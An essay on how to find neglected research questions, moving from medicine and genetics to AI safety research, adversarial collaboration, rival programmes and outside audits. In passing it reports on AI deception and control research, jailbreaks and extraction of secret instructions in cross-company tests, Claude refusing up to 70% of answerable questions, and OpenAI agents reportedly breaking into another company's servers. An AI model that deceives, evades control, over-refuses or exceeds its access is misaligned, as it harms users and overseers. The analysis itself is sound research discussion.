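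Eye disease shows how this can go wrong. *Global Ophthalmology Research Output Relative to Disease Burden and National Income, 2011–2021* covers five kinds of eye disease. Refractive disorders, such as short sight, accounted for 45.4% of the burden and 23.2% of the papers, while glaucoma accounted for 5.2% of the burden and 30.6% of the papers. If the assumption about doubling held, one more paper on refractive disorders would do about 11 times as much good as one more on glaucoma. But glasses already correct most refractive disorders, and many people can't get glasses. Evans and colleagues point out more generally that a disease can go on causing harm because existing knowledge has not reached the places that need it. A low ratio is a reason to look more closely, but more research may not be what is needed.

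DALYs also count only harm that is already happening. In 2018, Covid-19 had a burden of zero.

### What patients and clinicians ask for

Another approach is to ask the people who will use the research. The James Lind Alliance, a British non-profit initiative, brings together patients, carers and clinicians to agree on the most important unanswered questions about a condition. Its partnerships can't take commercial funding, according to *Overarching Priorities for Health and Care Research in the United Kingdom*.

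Crowe, Fenton and colleagues (2015) describe the process in *Patients’, clinicians’ and the research communities’ priorities for treatment research*. A partnership first surveys patients, carers and clinicians about the questions they would like research to answer. It merges similar questions and removes any that an up-to-date review of the evidence has settled. The public then votes on the rest, usually online, to produce a shortlist of up to 30. At a final workshop, small groups rank the shortlist, swap members and rank it again, until everyone agrees on a top ten.

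Crowe and colleagues compared the treatments in the priorities of 14 partnerships with those in random samples of British clinical trials from 2003 to 2012. These are the figures that Crowe and colleagues published in a later correction:

| Type of treatment | Patients' and clinicians' priorities | Non-commercial trials | Commercial trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs and vaccines | 18% | 37% | 86% |
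| Surgery, radiotherapy, devices and diagnosis | 23% | 31% | 11% |
| Exercise, psychological therapy, education, diet, social care and others | 59% | 32% | 3% |

Companies predictably favored drugs, but researchers without commercial funding also tested them about twice as often as the priorities would suggest. Some may have chosen drugs because drug trials are easier to design and interpret, and others may not have thought of the alternatives. After the asthma partnership asked for research on breathing exercises, a leading lung specialist said that researchers would never otherwise have recognized how much support the topic had. A funder then paid for a trial.

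The results depend on whom a partnership asks. Patients know which treatments they would like to try, but they are unlikely to ask for a study of a protein they have never heard of. In alignment, a similar exercise could start by asking the people who decide whether to release a model, and the people the model might harm, what they would need to know.

### What turns up when nobody chooses

Genetics offers a standard that depends less on opinion. Some experiments measure thousands of genes at once, so researchers don't decide beforehand which ones are involved in a disease. They can then compare the genes these experiments link to the disease with the genes that scientists write about.

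In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* (2018), Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues found that a small set of chemical, physical and biological properties explains much of why some genes get more attention from researchers than others. Together with what scientists know about related genes in laboratory organisms, these properties predict how many papers are published on a human gene, when the first one appears, and how much US government funding the gene attracts.

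Little-studied genes often turn up in the large experiments. *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* finds that researchers drop them when they summarise and write up their results. Later studies don't pick them up again. In this case, anyone can find the neglected questions by comparing the full results with what the researchers chose to discuss.

*COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* reports that research on genes linked to Covid-19 also followed earlier patterns, but acknowledges that each gene's importance was not yet known. An experiment can show that a gene is involved without showing how much it matters.

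### Drawing a map of the gaps

Researchers in medicine and international development often lay out existing studies in a table called an evidence gap map. They decide what the map will cover, then list treatments or policies as rows and outcomes as columns. Next they search databases with fixed terms and discard the studies that don't fit. They read the rest and place each study in the cells that match what it covers. Each cell shows how many studies it contains and often how reliable they are.

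A map of research on catching dishonest AI models might look like this, with invented numbers:

| | Chatting with a person | Working alone for days | Writing to other AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioning the model | 60 | 1 | 2 |
| Reading its written reasoning | 40 | 3 | 0 |
| Inspecting its internal activity | 25 | 0 | 0 |

A grid like this can raise questions that nobody had in mind. Three methods and three settings give nine combinations, and whoever made the table may never have considered some of them, such as inspecting a model's internal activity while it writes to other agents.

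The map doesn't show whether an empty cell matters or whether anyone could fill it, so readers still need a standard for judging which questions need study. A full cell can also mislead. All 60 studies in the first cell might have used the same kind of question, and a model that had learned to handle that kind would pass them all.

### What AI safety researchers study

AI safety has no equivalent of the DALY, because nobody knows how much harm each fault will do. People have to rely on substitutes such as lawsuits, specialists' opinions or official lists of priorities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is one such list. Its headings include loss-of-control risk and secure infrastructure for evaluations.

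*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) used lawsuits as a guide to neglected questions. The researchers collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They used a language model to help pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort them into eight categories. The companies' work was increasingly about alignment and testing models before release. Research on bias came mostly from universities.

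Strauss and colleagues then searched titles and abstracts for words connected with risky uses of AI, such as medicine and finance, and with problems such as misinformation, persuasion and copyright. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' papers matched. The companies had about eight papers on misinformation, after adjusting for shared authorship, and the universities had 53.

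These percentages are shares of all papers on generative AI. Only about 16% of the companies' papers concerned safety or reliability, so 4% is not as small as it sounds. But many of the matching papers were not about safety. For example, only 18% of those on finance were. The search would also have missed a study of manipulation that used none of the chosen words. The figures are better evidence that companies published little on misinformation than of how much safety research there was on each risk.

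A newer count, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences accepted from 2019 to mid-2026, again from titles and abstracts. The model labelled 2,328 (4.2%) as AI safety. The share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. Three quarters of the safety papers date from 2025 and 2026, so most are too recent for the sample that Strauss and colleagues used.

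Arb Research, a research consultancy, publishes a yearly review of technical AI safety that includes preprints and blog posts. The 2025 edition links to about 800 pieces of work, up from about 300 the year before, partly because the reviewers searched harder. It sorts them into about 70 research agendas and keeps a "graveyard" of inactive ones. For each agenda, the reviewers also guess which problems it would help solve from a list of known alignment problems, such as an AI that can fool its human supervisors. Readers can use these guesses to look for problems that few agendas address.

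### What specialists think is missing

None of these counts shows which topics deserve more work. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked specialists to rate the importance and tractability of 105 areas of technical research from 1 to 5. An area was important if solving its main problems would greatly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or doing more than $10 billion of damage. It was tractable if an extra $10 million over two years would lead to clear progress. The researchers multiplied the two average ratings to score how promising each area was.

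Of the 515 researchers invited, 53 replied. Each rated only the areas they knew, about five on average. Forecasting which abilities will emerge as models grow scored highest, at 21.25 (5.00 × 4.25), but only three people had rated its importance. If one of them had given it a 3 instead of a 5, it would have dropped to sixth place.

The survey asked how much an area matters, not how much work it already gets, so it doesn't measure neglect by itself. One can make a rough comparison with the conference papers:

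| Topic | Share of safety papers at the three conferences | Related areas among the survey's top 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (how models work internally) | 28% | 13th |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 2.4% | 2nd, 3rd and 5th |
| Monitoring | 2.3% | 4th |
| Safety when several AI agents interact | 1.9% | 7th, 8th and 11th |
| Control (using a model safely even if it works against its developers) | 0.4% | 15th |

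The interaction of several agents looks neglected on these figures, because the specialists rated it highly but it has 45 of the 2,328 papers. The comparison is weaker evidence that control is neglected. Control has only nine papers, but Arb Research lists Redwood Research, the UK's AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as working on it, and much of that work appears outside conferences. Some of it may also have been counted under monitoring.

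### Where the counts go wrong

The control papers show that which questions appear neglected depends heavily on the categories used and on where people look. Strauss and colleagues allowed each paper only one category, so some studies of sycophancy counted as alignment and could not also count as research on the effects of released products. A reader who looked only at the second category would have seen a gap that was partly a result of this rule.

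A more serious problem is that people usually derive the categories from existing research. O'Brien and colleagues took theirs mainly from a published overview of the field and revised them with about 15 experts, but the specialists who took the survey still suggested 16 missing areas. The ranking also left out 29 of the 105 areas because too few people had rated them. Few people can rate an area that hardly anyone works on, so this statistically reasonable rule may have removed some of the most neglected areas.

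The number of papers is a poor measure of research effort. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people work full time on what it calls iterative alignment, adjusting a model's behaviour through further training. Most of them are at companies, which may have little reason to publish their work. AI agents, on the other hand, can inflate the number of papers. If Anthropic had submitted a separate paper on each of the roughly 1,600 attempts in its August 2026 study, and conferences had accepted them all, the total number of safety papers would have risen by more than two thirds without adding any new questions.

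Companies also leave some of their research unpublished. Strauss and colleagues found a steep fall in Google DeepMind's publications between 2023 and 2024, and mention reports that it was holding papers back for competitive reasons. *Methodology*, the page that explains how Arb Research compiled its review, acknowledges that using only public information makes its picture wrong by an unknown amount. An apparent gap may therefore be a question that a company has studied privately. Unpublished work doesn't help outsiders judge the company's model, but a funder might waste money repeating it.

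Some important questions get little work because nobody knows how to make progress. In the survey, securing access to AI systems scored 4.75 for importance but 2.75 for tractability. Extracting information that a model holds but doesn't output scored 4.25 and 3.25. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that problems like these need larger and longer programmes. Their definition of tractability puts such problems at a disadvantage because it is based on a budget of $10 million over two years, which may be too little to get started.

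Finally, the specialists may all overlook the same thing. O'Brien and colleagues found most of them through papers the team had cited as examples of each area, so people whose questions had not yet produced a paper were less likely to be invited. Specialists in one field may also know little about its neighbours. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) used a language model to judge how far 3,555 papers on AI safety or AI ethics engaged with the other field, and 95.4% fell in the lowest group. Most papers on any subject don't discuss neighbouring fields, so this is only weak evidence of a blind spot. But the ethics papers also deal more with injustice and present harms, and the safety papers more with future risks, so a survey of specialists in either field would probably miss questions that those in the other consider obvious.

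### Which gaps can a map show?

Maps and surveys work best for questions that somebody has already written down. They can show that a known problem has few studies, that nobody has combined a familiar method with a familiar setting, or that users want something researchers don't provide. Using several standards helps because each can reveal gaps that the others don't. A developer could start with the decision it has to make, list what it would need to know, and have AI agents sort the existing research under those headings. Agents can do this cheaply and keep the results up to date, though people would need to check a sample.

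Questions that fit none of the headings are harder to find. In the terms of section one, a map compares R only with the part of Q its makers thought of, so it gives no ratio for the rest. Adding a heading called "other" won't help, because nobody would know what to search for under it.

Data collected without a particular question in mind can help find some neglected questions. Strauss and colleagues want companies to give outside researchers access to records of how deployed models behave. Researchers could read a random sample, note everything that went wrong, and check whether anyone was studying it, much as geneticists can compare all their results with the ones they write about. This could reveal a fault that nobody had listed. But the researchers would have to recognise it as a fault, and the records can't contain one that no deployed model has shown yet. One specialist in the survey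 by O'Brien and colleagues had a similar worry about hidden abilities in AI models. Detecting the ones researchers already suspect may be feasible, but finding those nobody expects could be much harder.

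## Can rival teams and outside reviewers find what a research programme omits?

People who share a view of their field can easily overlook the same question. A rival who thinks they are wrong has more reason to look for what they missed. Scientists who disagree in this way usually publish critiques and replies, and neither side gives way. In an adversarial collaboration, they instead design a study together and decide what the possible results would mean before they have any.

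Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, tried adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree run experiments together, and drew up a protocol for others. The opponents can ask a colleague they trust to act as arbiter. They agree on a first experiment, and each says which results would change their mind, at least to some extent, and how they would explain results they don't expect. The arbiter writes this down so that nobody can misremember it. Everyone accepts in advance that the first experiment will be inconclusive, so each side may propose another after seeing the results. The arbiter controls the data and can publish with one side if the other refuses to cooperate. If the opponents still disagree, they publish one paper in which each writes a separate discussion.

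Barbara Mellers, Ralph Hertwig and Daniel Kahneman thought they had invented adversarial collaboration. In a 2001 *Erratum*, they apologised to Gary Latham, Miriam Erez and Edwin Locke, who had used much the same method in 1988.

### A disagreement about Linda

The dispute concerned a well-known experiment in which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and cared deeply about discrimination as a student. Most people thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman and Tversky argued that people judge by resemblance, and Linda sounds more like a feminist bank teller than a typical bank teller.

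Ralph Hertwig suspected that the wording partly caused the error. "Bank tellers and active feminists" could mean everyone in either group, just as inviting "friends and colleagues" to a party means inviting both groups. Hertwig predicted that people would stop making the error if the phrase were "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement", while Kahneman predicted that they would continue. They agreed that people would not make the error with "bank tellers who are feminists".

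Barbara Mellers served as arbiter and collected the data. Students estimated how many of 100 people like Linda would fit a description, and different students judged each description. If the average estimate for a combined description was higher than for bank tellers alone, the students as a group had made the error.

| Experiment | Other categories each student judged | Bank tellers | Combined with "and" | Combined with "and are" | Combined with "who are" |
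|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, designed jointly | One | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 | 34.6 |
| Second, proposed by Hertwig | None | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 | 23.1 |
| Third, proposed by Kahneman | Five | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 | Not tested |

Kahneman was right about "and are" in the first and third experiments, and Hertwig was right in the second. Nobody had expected the result to depend on whether students also judged other categories, such as high school teachers. The opponents agreed that the extra categories made students compare, but disagreed about the effect of comparing. Hertwig conceded that ambiguous wording was only one cause of the error, and Kahneman conceded that people do not always judge by resemblance.

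This gives reason to hope that rivals will expose missing questions. Neither man had set out to study the effect of the other categories, but they discovered it because each could change a detail of the design that the other would have left alone.

The discovery did not settle the original dispute. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated the work in 2021 in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*. According to FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects*, an entry in a database of replications, they found the error again for Linda but not for a second character called James, and they found no support for Hertwig's explanation.

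### Two theories of consciousness

A much larger collaboration tested two theories of how the brain produces conscious experience. Researchers in this field had a particular reason to want such a collaboration, because the methods they choose can predict which theory a study will support, regardless of its results, according to a finding cited by Mudrik (2025).

Global neuronal workspace theory holds that people become conscious of something when regions towards the front of the brain broadcast it widely. Integrated information theory holds that consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself. The theory's supporters think the relevant network is mainly at the back of the brain.

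*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) describes a collaboration between supporters of the two theories and neutral researchers. They registered their predictions, the criteria for passing and how they would interpret each outcome before neutral teams ran the experiment and analysed the data. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and made-up letters for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds each. The teams recorded brain activity with scanners, magnetic sensors and, in epilepsy patients, electrodes in the brain.

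| Question | Workspace theory | Integrated information theory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does brain activity reveal what a person sees? | At the front as well as the back | Best at the back, and the front adds nothing | Both areas revealed the kind of image, but mostly only the back revealed which way it faced. Adding the front did not help |
| What happens while the image stays on the screen? | A burst at the front when it appears and another when it disappears | Activity at the back for as long as it lasts | There was a burst at the start but not at the end. Some electrodes at the back stayed active throughout |
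| Which regions act in step? | The front and specialised visual regions, briefly | Regions at the back, throughout | The measure chosen in advance supported neither. An exploratory one found brief links with the front |

The missing burst was the most serious problem for workspace theory, since none of 655 electrodes at the front of the brain showed the predicted pattern. The main problem for integrated information theory was the lack of lasting synchrony at the back of the brain. Ferrante and colleagues declined to pick a winner and let each theory's supporters interpret the results in a separate section.

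The collaboration did not prevent a fight. The New York Times (2025) reports that Hakwan Lau, a neuroscientist with a theory of his own, reviewed the paper for *Nature* and doubted that it meaningfully tested the theories. Lau then helped write an open letter, with 124 signatories, that called integrated information theory pseudoscience and argued that the experiment had not tested the theory's fundamental claims. Giulio Tononi, who developed the theory, replied with Albantakis and other colleagues in *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness* that such attacks expose a crisis in the field's dominant approach.

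The critics were partly right about the fundamental claims. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematical or computational core of either theory is hard to test, so they tested what each theory's supporters say about particular brain regions. A supporter could revise those claims and keep the core. Lau saw no sign that the results had affected the theories. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist who admired the study, thought the most one could hope for was that other people would change their minds.

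### What rivals leave out

An experiment can decide between rival teams only if they predict different results. Rivals therefore have little reason to test a belief they share or to study a subject that neither addresses.

The New York Times notes that a 2021 survey counted 29 theories of consciousness. This experiment was designed around two, and both could be wrong. Some of the predictions also follow from other theories, so confirming those predictions would not have shown which theory was right.

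Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026), in *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, argue that researchers test many of the theories on the same few measurements. They looked for experiments on experiences that feel good or bad, and found none in their main sample and only 6 of 57 under their loosest definition. They point out that such an experiment could not settle a dispute between theories that make no claim about these feelings. An adversarial collaboration is therefore unlikely to include one, however much the answer matters. The count is only a rough guide, because they chose their sample by judgement and their own theory covers some of the neglected subjects.

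More rounds of testing between the same rivals may not reveal what both omit. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes planned tests of the same two theories in monkeys and mice. These should provide better data on the points where the theories disagree, but not on questions that neither addresses.

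The Linda study shows why shared beliefs deserve a test too. Hertwig and Kahneman agreed about "who are", and the first experiment proved them both wrong. They would not have found out if they had tested only the phrase they disagreed about. Opponents could routinely include in their tests at least one prediction that everyone expects to succeed.

Two alignment research groups might disagree about whether a model's written reasoning reveals its aims. They could design an excellent test of this while both assuming that a model keeps the same aims throughout a long task.

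### Why keep rival programmes going?

Rivals can also work separately for years, each with their own questions and methods. The philosopher Imre Lakatos gave a classic argument for this in *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970). He argues that when a prediction fails, scientists protect the core of their theory by changing less important assumptions around it. That is reasonable as long as the changes lead to new predictions that succeed. If they only explain away failures, the programme is degenerating. A single failed prediction is therefore seldom enough to judge a programme, and scientists need a rival programme to compare it with.

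One of Lakatos's examples is William Prout's 1815 idea that every atom's weight is a whole multiple of a hydrogen atom's. Chlorine's atomic weight is about 35.5, which seemed to refute the idea. Chemists later learned that chlorine is a mixture of atoms with weights close to 35 and 37. If everyone had dropped Prout's idea at the first contrary measurement, nobody would have been looking for an explanation that could save it.

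Philip Kitcher, whose account of significance came up earlier, asked in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) how a community should divide its effort. Suppose ten teams want to solve a problem and exactly one of two approaches can work. Approach A has a 60% chance of being the right one and B has a 40% chance. Each team on the right approach has an even chance of solving the problem, independently of the others. If all ten teams choose A, the chance that someone succeeds is

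*0.6 × (1 − 0.5¹⁰) = 0.60.*

The chance rises to 80% if one team moves to B, and to 97% if five teams work on each approach. But every team that considers only which approach is more likely to succeed will pick A.

Kitcher argued that ambition can solve this. If the successful teams share the credit equally, each of ten teams on A can expect 6% of it, while a lone team on B can expect 20%. Teams will keep moving from A to B until six are on A and four are on B, which also gives a 97% chance of success.

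*The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Zollman, 2010) examines how a scientific community can settle on an answer too early. Its main example is ulcer research, where scientists long neglected bacteria as a cause after Palmer's study. In the paper's simulations, scientists choose between two methods and learn from one another's results. Communities in which everyone sees every result agree faster, but more often agree on the worse method.

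The small studies in the propagandist example show why it can help to keep research groups apart. About 26% of them made the better treatment look worse. If one group runs such a study and everyone else follows its result, the whole field has a 26% chance of dropping the better treatment. If four groups each run a study before seeing the others' results, the chance that all four drop it is 0.26⁴, or about 0.5%. Large studies rarely mislead in this way, so keeping groups apart matters mostly when studies are small.

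Rivalry takes extra work in both examples. Half of the ten teams may spend years on an approach that can't work, and the four groups run four studies where one might have been enough. Rivalry also delays agreement and may prevent it. Zollman found that either limited communication or stubborn scientists could keep both methods in use long enough, but a community with both failed to reach the truth because it never agreed. A developer with a release date can't wait for agreement, but it can at least treat a question as open while serious rivals still disagree about it.

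A company that runs AI agents can assign some of them to the less popular approach, so it doesn't need to rely on their ambition. It would also have to keep their methods from converging too soon, as happened when Anthropic's agents started from different ideas.

### Two companies test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) summarises Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models. None of the four models seemed seriously misaligned, but three were too willing to help with misuse, such as making drugs.

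In its half of the joint evaluation, OpenAI (2025) found that Claude models were good at resisting attempts to extract secret instructions but were easier to trick into breaking their safety training than OpenAI's reasoning models. On questions designed to provoke invented facts, Claude refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often and made more things up. A company that tested only for invented facts could miss how unhelpful its model had become, and a rival has a strong incentive to report that problem.

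OpenAI said some of Anthropic's tests, on whistleblowing, "bizarre behaviour", and spirituality and gratitude, went beyond the areas it prioritised internally. This is direct evidence that a rival can ask questions a company has not concentrated on, but not that the answers matter for safety. OpenAI also found that many of Anthropic's other tests closely matched its own research agenda, so the two companies may share many gaps.

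Some of the tests were poorly suited to finding a rival's particular weaknesses. In one, OpenAI tested Claude by replaying conversations that its human testers had developed by attacking specific models. Claude did well, but OpenAI warned that other models may have vulnerabilities the test does not cover. Testers might have found different faults if they had spent the same time attacking Claude.

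This was not an adversarial collaboration, because each company used its own tests and the companies did not have to agree on what a result would mean. The models were already public, so the results came too late to influence their release. OpenAI cautioned against drawing sweeping conclusions, and all these models are now well out of date.

### AI critics

Developers can create rivals more easily by telling one AI agent to attack another's work. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (Fa and Culjak, 2026) proposes that agents should first search for ways a claim could fail, and that no result should count as complete without the best attempt to refute it. Reviewers would get the data and code and use their own agent to try to refute the main claim. Scientists have always known they should try to refute claims, but it took time they preferred to spend on the next paper.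 AI agents that can produce an analysis with very little time or money can also attack one with very little of either.

To show the need for this, Fa and Culjak gave two agents the same American health survey. They told one to find that people with more vitamin D are less depressed, and the other to find no link. Each succeeded with defensible methods. These are the estimated changes in a depression score from 0 to 27 for each extra 10 units of vitamin D:

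| Agent's goal | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Find a link | −0.045 | −0.068 to −0.023 |
| Find no link | +0.005 | −0.050 to +0.060 |

The results conflict less than the agents' conclusions suggest. The first estimate lies inside the second interval, which is more than twice as wide as the first. The second agent used a less precise analysis that couldn't detect the link, so it had not ruled the link out. A critic that compared the intervals would have noticed this, and that both estimated effects are tiny.

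How well critics can find omissions depends on the claim they attack. If the claim is that a training method reduces lying on one benchmark, critics will look for mistakes in that experiment. Any danger counts against the claim that a model is safe to release, so critics of that claim have a reason to ask questions the original researchers did not. Developers would learn more from critics by giving them the broad claim. Fa and Culjak also stress that reanalysing old data cannot replace a new experiment that could prove a claim wrong.

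One suggestion is to use the same agent as author and critic, which can catch careless mistakes, but the critic would share the author's blind spots. Bowkis and colleagues add that agents trained against the same reward model, a program that scores their answers during training, inherit its biases. A critic from another company would avoid some of these problems. But most developers train on much of the same public text, and their agents read the same published papers, so different models could still overlook the same questions.

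A second critic is useful to the extent that it catches gaps the first one missed. Suppose the first critic misses 30 of 100 gaps. A copy of it might miss 27 of those 30, while a weaker model that misses half of all gaps, but for unrelated reasons, would miss only about 15. So a developer might do better to add a weaker but different critic than another copy of the best one.

Developers could measure how well critics find omissions. Bowkis and colleagues propose that one team have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team try to find them with AI help. The same exercise would work for omissions if the first team removed every study of some important topic. It can't measure how well critics find topics that nobody on the first team has thought of.

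### What outsiders may see and ask

Human reviewers from outside a company don't share its agents' training and may not share its commercial interests, but they depend on the company for evidence. Bowman and colleagues published their 2025 risk report with an internal review and an independent one by METR. A reviewer who can assess only the company's own argument, as METR did with the August 2026 report, is unlikely to notice which experiments the company never ran.

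Outside review will soon become more common. The White House said on 3 December 2026 that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and to form internal safety teams, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Both steps carry out voluntary commitments the companies made in September. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

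Financial auditors check a company's accounts against accounting rules and don't usually ask whether it should be in a different business. If auditors of AI companies work the same way, they will check whether a company followed its safety procedures. That would be useful, but a company could pass even if its procedures omit a serious danger. To find such a danger, auditors would need permission to ask their own questions and to hear from staff who think the company is neglecting something.

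A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows how sensitive such contacts can be. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said it dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust" after an investigation found they had violated policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

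The three researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate an incident in which its agents broke into another company's servers. He said talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving people's ability to monitor AI and, according to the researchers' letter, had removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

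OpenAI has not publicly identified the information it says the researchers mishandled, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company can have good reasons to control what its staff share, since details of an unreleased model could help competitors or attackers. But the researchers feared that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. An auditor can ask for the records of every experiment a company ran, but may need its staff to say which experiments it decided not to run.
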